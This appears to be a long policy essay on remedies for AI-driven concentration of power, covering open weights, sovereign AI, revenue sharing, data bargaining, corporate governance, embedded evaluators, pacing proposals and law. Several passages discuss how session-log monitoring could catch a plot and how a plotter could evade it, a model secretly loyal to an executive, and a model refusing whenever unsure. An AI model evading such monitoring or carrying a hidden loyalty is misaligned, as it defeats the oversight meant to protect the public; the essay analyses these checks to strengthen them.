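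Open weights do not remove the need for expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need at least 13 chips. A hospital chain could afford them, but most people would rent the model from a cloud company, perhaps one of the five that own most of the world's AI chips. But many cloud companies could offer the same model, so customers would have some choice.

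A bigger weakness is that the supply of models depends on companies that can stop publishing them at any time. A developer may publish its models to win users while it is behind, then keep new ones private once it is ahead. Users would still have the old models, but these would lose value as better closed ones appeared.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes countering the dominance of large models by combining thousands of smaller ones. "Judge" models would assess what each is good at, and a "router" would send every question to the most suitable one, so a small team with an excellent legal model could find customers without building a general chatbot. Several of the paper's authors work for Martian, a company that develops routers. If most people used the same router, its owner could decide which developers got any business, much as Google decides which websites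 people find.

### Sovereign AI and what industrial policy can reach

A country pursues "sovereign AI" when it tries to secure its own models, data or computing power so that no foreign government or company can cut it off. This remedy addresses dominance by one or two countries. Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model with published training data, in September 2025. South Korea chose five teams to build national models that year. In January 2026 it eliminated one of them, the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model used a component from China's Alibaba. The remaining teams still rely on Nvidia's chips.

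Few countries could replace every link in the AI supply chain. In the study that measured the chain's concentration, Akimitsu asks which links a government could realistically duplicate. Competition authorities cannot order a foreign state to share its refineries or create a second company that makes ASML's machines. Industrial policy can help where concentration comes from investment rather than geology.

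For every mineral in the study with known reserves, reserves are the least concentrated, production is more concentrated and processing is the most concentrated. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, graphite scores 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for production and 8,649 for processing. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of its graphite. Other countries could therefore build refineries, though each would need a reliable supply of ore, a buyer and enough time to learn the process.

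Akimitsu recommends a guaranteed minimum price or guaranteed purchases to protect new plants from a price war with an established producer. Suppose, with invented costs, that a plant recovers 50 tonnes of gallium a year, about 5% of world output, at a cost of $400 a kilogram, and the dominant producer cuts the market price to $200. A government that guaranteed $400 would pay the $200 difference on 50,000 kilograms, or $10 million a year. The United States has already used this method for rare earths: in July 2025 its Defense Department guaranteed the mining company MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for ten years.

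How far this can go depends on the material.

- Gallium is the easiest, because existing refineries could add recovery equipment. The ore and zinc they already process could yield five times the world's current production.
- Graphite can also be made artificially, but China makes more than 90% of the battery-grade kind, so switching to it would increase dependence.
- Half the world's cobalt reserves are in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Battery makers are already switching to designs without cobalt, and recycling helps.
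- Rare earths and tungsten are the hardest. Magnets without rare earths have about a tenth of the strength, so governments may need stockpiles while they build refineries.

Akimitsu cites encouraging precedents, including South Korea's support for heavy industry, whose benefits lasted for decades after the subsidies ended. However, economists may know more about such successes than about the many subsidised factories that closed, and Akimitsu describes the likely gains as limited. The study's detailed advice is also about minerals, and adding a gallium plant to an existing refinery is a much smaller task than building a rival to ASML, which would mean repeating about two decades of work.

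Sovereign AI can also concentrate power, which it is meant to prevent. A government that owns its country's only advanced model no longer has to worry about pressure from the United States or China, but it may become more dangerous to its own citizens. Having several national suppliers, or sharing a model among countries, would reduce that danger but cost more.

### Sharing the income

A government could change who receives the income from AI instead of who makes it. In the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Promising early should be easier because no company expects to pay much soon.

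Suppose that world output is $100 trillion, and a company promises 1% of its profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion (0.1% and 1% of world output) and 20% of any profits above that. If it made $150 billion, it would owe $500 million. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe $9 billion on the lower band and $200 billion on the upper one, in total about a tenth of its profits.

No leading developer has signed such a clause. OpenAI came closest by capping investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for its earliest investors, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A voluntary promise is weakest when profits are large enough to make it expensive, because the company can then pay for the legal work needed to change it.

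OpenAI's restructuring left its charitable foundation with a stake of about a quarter of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. The foundation has since completed a $50 million programme of grants to American non-profits and promised another $50 million for 2026, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Each sum is about 0.04% of the stake's value. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks, so its eventual spending could be far larger. It decides who receives both the grants and the pledged money.

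A public wealth fund would give citizens a claim that does not depend on a company's generosity. The government would own shares in AI companies and pay out part of the returns, as Alaska does with its oil money. Alaska paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. An AI fund would have to be very large to pay every American that much. If it held a 10% stake in a company worth $1 trillion and paid out 4% of the stake's value a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get about $12 a year. If it held 10% of companies worth $20 trillion in total, each would get about $235.

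Alaska's residents do not have a secure right to the money either. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that politicians may decide each year how much to pay, and they have often paid less than the traditional formula would give.

Taxes are the most familiar method and the only one that already raises large sums. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of their revenue from models. Such a tax would help the United States much more than countries that only buy AI. Canada tried to tax the local revenue of foreign technology companies but dropped the tax in June 2025, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. In January 2026, governments agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of a global minimum tax. Companies can ignore a voluntary international scheme even more easily, as the Cali Fund's first contribution of $1,000 suggests.

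### Bargaining over data

The people whose writing, research and records AI companies use could also demand payment together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues for this on the grounds that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero even if it was expensive to produce. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of analysing information have given its producers some protection, but AI makes the analysis easy. More of the value therefore goes to whoever has the capital to act on the results. At the extreme, investors would pool their money under a few decision-makers, which Vincent and colleagues call a "capital singularity".

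Vincent and colleagues propose that organisations trusted by the producers hold the information. They argue that publishing everything would not solve the problem, because the richest companies can do the most with public information.

1. Journalists, scientists, patients or other groups pool the rights to their information and appoint an organisation to represent them.
2. They block ways for AI companies to obtain the same information without a deal, such as copying it from websites.
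3. Researchers estimate how much the pooled information improves a model, so that both sides can judge an offer.
4. The organisation negotiates payment, reports on how the company uses the information, and limits on what it may do with it.
5. The organisation releases information gradually and can hold back new material if the company breaks the agreement.

The producers have to act together to bargain. Suppose 10,000 writers supply a developer that would lose $100 million if they all withdrew. One writer's withdrawal would have almost no effect, because the others cover similar subjects, but together the writers could ask for up to $10,000 each. If only half of them joined, and losing their work cost the developer just $10 million, each member could get at most $2,000. A coalition therefore needs most of the producers in its field, or information that nobody else has.

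Competition law may hinder people from selling their data collectively, since sellers who jointly set a price can look like an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state that such ventures are lawful, though they concede that organised labour could become an unhealthy cartel. They also ask for better ways to value data and simpler ways for people to control how companies use it. They hope for support from AI safety campaigners and from large technology companies, which would get more reliable information in return. Their hope for the companies' support is optimistic, because a company that can take data for free gains little from helping the data's owners to organise.

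Authors and news publishers have won payments by acting together, but this approach has limits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each book, to settle a joint lawsuit by authors. But the claim concerned pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training on legally bought books was fair use. Companies can also stop using the material rather than pay for it. When Canada required large platforms to pay for news in 2023, Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from its services there.

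Paying for data could also increase concentration among developers, because a licence is another fixed cost. Vincent and colleagues suggest, as a partial solution, that organisations share some data freely with everyone except the market leaders.

### Whether money changes who is in control

The strongest objection to wealth funds, taxes and windfall promises is that people can receive a generous payment and still have no say. On Philip Pettit's account, someone who lives comfortably at another person's discretion is still dominated. If AI supplied most public revenue, the government might also come to depend less on its citizens, as some oil states do.

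Supporters can reply that money helps people to resist. Someone with a guaranteed income can refuse a bad job, join a strike or support an independent newspaper. But this works only if the law prevents anyone from stopping the payments to punish opponents.

Public ownership could bring voting rights as well as dividends. Norway's oil fund votes at the annual meetings of thousands of companies. The American government, by contrast, took no board seat when it acquired almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and it agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A fund that used its votes would have more control over AI, but its officials would hold that control, and a president who could dismiss them might gain the most power.

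Data bargaining goes further than the other schemes here, because a contract can restrict what a company does with a model as well as set what it pays. A medical research group could forbid an insurer to use its patients' records to set prices. The group would lose some of this power once the insurer had trained a model on the records, since nobody can yet reliably remove particular information from a trained model. It would then have to rely on the courts, or on the insurer's need for newer records.

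## Remedies that constrain those in control

Some remedies leave the most capable AI with a few companies and governments but restrict what they may do with it. These remedies address the last two steps of the argument by making it harder to turn a lead in AI into control and by adding checks that still work if voters, rivals and employees are weak. Their strength depends on who verifies compliance and what happens to anyone who breaks the rules. Most of them apply only to companies, although a power grab is more likely to start inside a government.

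### Boards, trusts and founders' shares

A company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, using a structure meant to protect the company's decisions from investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable shares. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. Leaders' dependence on their staff usually limits their power, but OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, and the board could not run the company without them.

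Anthropic's founders wanted a structure that could withstand such pressure. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic thought this was not enough because the legal form does not make directors answer to the public, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its board. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can replace directors who refuse to do so.

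When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These matters include the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders decide by majority how to cast their joint vote, so four of them can control it. If the trust has its intended five members and they also decide by majority, three trustees and four founders could choose the whole board. This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases, but it gives control to very few people.

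The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* points out that SpaceX's share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic's spreads it among seven executives. Six of them can outvote the seventh. But the founders have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and two of them are siblings, so they may be less independent of one another than seven strangers.

Stockholders were originally meant to check the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a safeguard that relies on a supermajority of stockholders, with a threshold that rises over time. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, no supermajority can form without them. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's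 *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The members of the board's separate safety and risk committee come from outside the company's management.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on safety conditions, including a committee that can halt the release of a model. Public officials can enforce those conditions, whereas Anthropic's trustees answer to nobody outside the company. But no board or trust can control how a government uses a model once it has one.

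### Shared control, logs and whistleblowers

A board would struggle to catch an executive who secretly changed a model's training. A company can make such changes harder to hide by requiring two people from different departments to approve any change to training, as banks do for large transfers. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few employees can use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This leaves fewer people who could steal a model, but also fewer who could notice if one of them misused it.

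Logs of what people ask an AI system to do can partly replace those witnesses. Suppose that an independent reviewer reads a random 5% of all sessions and always recognises wrongdoing. Then

chance of detection = 1 − 0.95^(number of incriminating sessions)

If each session with a model independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, a plot that takes five sessions has a 23% chance of detection, and one that takes 50 has a 92% chance. A complicated plot that needs many sessions is therefore more likely to be caught, just as a plot with many human helpers has more potential informers. Reviewing session logs works only if the plotter cannot edit the logs, exempt his own sessions or choose the reviewer. A government that runs a model on its own secure computers may also control the logs.

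People who find evidence of wrongdoing need to be able to report it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An engineer who found that a model was secretly loyal to an executive might struggle to show that it threatened harm of that kind. As AI does more of the work, fewer employees will be able to notice such problems.

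### Teaching models to refuse

Developers can also train a model to refuse unlawful orders, as a soldier or official might. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to withhold its help even if the company itself asks for it. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains subject to courts, elections and a free press, and is acting openly. The constitution absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy.

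OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is less specific about seizures of power. Its 2025 version rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining people's participation in civic life.

Refusals by models are a weaker check than refusals by people, because copies of the same model do not decide independently. A thousand officers may each respond differently to an order, but an argument that persuades one copy of Claude will probably persuade the others. If an order needed a thousand copies, n in the earlier calculation of whether everyone obeys would therefore be close to one.

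Whoever controls a model's training can remove the rules it is trained to follow. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company allows exceptions for specialised models, which might include those it builds for governments. No outsider can penalise Anthropic if a model breaks the constitution, though researchers can test whether models follow it because Anthropic publishes it.

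The rules also require difficult political judgments. Troops on the streets may be protecting an elected government or overthrowing it, and each side will claim to be lawful. A model that refused whenever it was unsure could disable a legitimate government in an emergency. A company that decides what counts as legitimate for a whole country's officials also has considerable political power. Legislatures could reduce that power by setting the rules for military and police systems.

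### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked every frontier company to accept "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

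Six people from METR now have desks, company computers and access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Two lower tiers give other organisations less access. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, need approval before they publish.

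Bank supervisors work for the state and have legal powers, while METR evaluates companies' models by invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, CNA reports. METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, which makes it more independent than a paid auditor. But it still relies on companies for access and free use of their models, and a company might not invite back an evaluator that criticised it too harshly.

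METR's first detailed study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows both the value of access and its limits. The study ran from August to October and was separate from the embedded programme. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. An ordinary outsider could not have contradicted the company on this, because the evidence included results from unreleased models.

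Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than it should. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to speed up too. His concern is reasonable, but the company decides when it applies. A court or an independent panel with access to the full text could settle disputes over redactions.

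METR's evaluators cannot see customer data, which protects people's privacy but hides some of the most serious abuses of power. The Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency are there for offensive cyber operations, according to a report relayed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Under this restriction, evaluators could not tell whether an agency had used a model against its own country's citizens.

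### Limits on the speed of development

Amodei also proposed slowing AI progress, without halting it completely, so that safety work and public debate can keep up. He calls this pacing. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

An agreement among rivals to slow AI development resembles a cartel because both restrict what customers can buy. Amodei acknowledges that the American government would have to exempt the companies from competition law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Such an exemption could reduce the danger from an AI race, but it would also give a few leading companies a say in how fast everyone else may move. A public agency could set the pace without the companies' consent, though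 it would need information from them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successor. Safety researchers could use that time to study the model. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

A simple model shows why the length of the wait matters. Let T be the days a company needs to build each new model with help from the last one, and w the length of the wait. Then

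time between generations = T + w

| Time to build the next model (T) | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 120 days | 134 days | 195 days |
| 14 days | 14 days | 28 days | 89 days |

The wait has the largest effect when AI makes research very fast. However short T becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. The actual slowdown would be smaller at first, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A company could also release many small improvements instead of one large one, unless the regulator counted them together.

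If only one company waited 90 days, it would give up all of a three-month lead. Even if every company in the agreement waited, the delay would help followers outside it. The rule also would not stop a government from using the AI it already has.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what it calls super intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises controls over its models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

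These layers could catch a careless engineer or an overconfident department, but would be less likely to catch a chief executive who controls the board, appoints the internal team and selects the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

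All four layers of the accord apply to companies, whereas a constitution normally limits what a government may do. The president signed it without accepting any limit on his own use of AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Palantir's Alex Karp attended the meeting but did not sign, although their companies supply software to the American government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

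The accord may still have some practical effect, because it leaves open turning its measures into law and American consumer law already prohibits deceptive claims. A company that advertised outside audits and never held them could face a lawsuit, though one that held weak audits would be much harder to sue.

### What the law requires of developers

The European Union has the strongest general powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order its developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these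 decisions in court.

The power to withdraw a model may matter more than the fine. A company that cares only about profit will break a rule if

gain from breaking it > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $60 billion and expects a safety delay to cost it $3 billion. The maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, so the developer would save money by ignoring the rule even if it were certain to be caught. But if a fifth of its revenue came from Europe, losing that market would cost it $12 billion a year. Excluding the model from Europe would hurt the Commission politically, because European hospitals and businesses would lose the model too.

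American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare reports that start-ups doubt this threshold will spare them the burden. The Decoder lists Illinois's SB 315 among similar transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

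A company's published framework may differ from its practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. An independent audit can narrow this gap by comparing the documents with the company's practice, but it needs a standard that the company can fail and a penalty if it does. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic supported a federal requirement to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

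Amodei's November proposal goes further and would let authorities block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release, under clear procedures, Mynavi News reports. Control over internal use is important because a group that wanted exclusive access to a powerful model would have no reason to release it, so a law that applied only to products on sale would miss that group.

The proposed tests would still miss some power grabs. In June, Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and automated research, according to The Decoder. Tests for loss of control might uncover a hidden loyalty, but none of the four areas directly covers someone abusing their authority over an obedient model. A model that is secure, reliable and useless to terrorists could still help a would-be dictator seize power.

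The federal government has moved cautiously. According to PPC Land (2026), a draft executive order in May 2026 would have given it 90 days to examine powerful models before release, but the version Trump signed in June, after the industry objected, allowed 30. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order (Fortune, 2026).

### Legal limits on the state

The EU's AI Act also restricts governments. It prohibits social scoring and generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places. The police may still use it to find missing people, counter imminent terrorist threats or locate suspects in serious crimes, but they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security, which gives a government that wants to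 repress its opponents a reason to call them a security threat.

In the United States, the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of a phone's past locations. Agencies have avoided this requirement by buying similar data from commercial brokers. An 1878 law limits the use of soldiers to enforce domestic law, but it allows exceptions and does not stop a president from automating a civilian police force. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it.

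Amodei has proposed limits on domestic autonomous weapons, restrictions on data brokers and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state, according to Ojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*. That right could help someone contest an automated tax or benefits decision without a lawyer.

A ruler who has already defeated the courts can ignore legal limits on their power. Until then, officials, soldiers and suppliers can use those limits to determine which orders they may refuse. Engineers can also build the limits into police and military systems as definite rules, which are much easier to test than a general instruction to resist tyranny.

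### International bodies and inspections

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue can only advise. The General Assembly also limited both to non-military uses of AI, so they can draw attention to a dangerous commercial practice but have no mandate to address an automated army.

A standards body like the one Demis Hassabis proposed at Evian could agree on what inspectors should look for, but governments would have to let them in. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and whose board can report a country to the UN Security Council. But North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty also lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and exempts them from the inspections that other members must accept. A similar AI treaty could prevent accidents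 while confirming the dominance of the United States and China.

Amodei compares an international speed limit to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the building or to reliable records of how its chips were used. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement.

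| Remedy | Who must comply | Who checks | What happens after a breach | Does it limit governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | The company's directors | The trustees | Trustees can replace a majority of the board | No |
| Rules for models | The developer's own models | The developer, and outsiders who test them | The developer can retrain the model | Only when they use a model that has the rules |
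| Embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer | Organisations the companies choose | Publication, subject to redactions | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Their own staff, auditors and boards | No penalty | No |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Developers selling in Europe | European Commission and courts | Fines or withdrawal of the model | No |
| EU bans on certain uses | Companies and public bodies | National regulators and courts | Penalties that vary by country | Yes, except in defence and national security |
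| UN panel and Dialogue | Nobody | Experts and governments advise | No penalty | No |

### Whether promises survive competition

Anthropic's history shows that voluntary promises can lapse. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Leads in AI have usually been short, so this condition removes most of the original promise.

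Anthropic could argue that a careful company that stops alone only lets a careless one take the lead. This is a fair argument against a unilateral pause, but it also shows why the promise was weak, since competition gives a company the strongest reason to abandon a safety pledge just when the pledge would make a difference.

Companies do sometimes slow their own development. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. The same blog concedes that the company mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That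 risk is some evidence that the delay was real, but it doesn't show whether six weeks was enough.

Rivals that support slowing down have not always slowed down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI as supporters of Amodei's call. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This did not break Google's promise, because pacing does not forbid releases and the promise was vague enough to allow almost anything.

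Even a precise threshold is of limited use if the company decides when it has been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that Anthropic appeared to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" level in its own policy. McCandlish said the company would publish its own assessment.

Evaluators embedded in every laboratory could make conditional promises more credible. A company may agree to slow down if its rivals do, but only if it can tell whether they have. The evaluators could confirm this without revealing trade secrets. They would still need legal backing to deal with a company that refused to admit them.

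### Who checks the government

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei devotes pages to making AI safe and none to the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also makes the usual objection to licensing, that the largest companies will write the rules and keep newcomers out.

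An agency that can only block models is less dangerous than one that runs them, because it gains no surveillance system or army of its own. But it could still abuse its power, for example by approving a model only if the company removed the rules that made the model refuse unlawful orders, or by delaying a company whose executives had criticised the president. Courts could reverse such decisions, but a company losing customers might give in before they ruled.

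Spreading enforcement among several bodies would reduce this risk. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for negligence even when they follow the regulations. A president who captured the federal agency would then still face state attorneys general, judges and injured people with a right to sue. Each could restrain an AI company, but a state such as California cannot inspect a Pentagon system or order the army to switch one off.

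Within the federal government, oversight is the responsibility of Congress, the courts and inspectors general, the officials who investigate their own departments. Fisher argues that new laws will not restrain a government with extremely capable AI unless its overseers have AI too. An inspector who can read 200 files a week cannot supervise a department whose software makes a million decisions a week. Better tools would help inspectors find abuses but would not protect them from being dismissed after reporting what they found. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.
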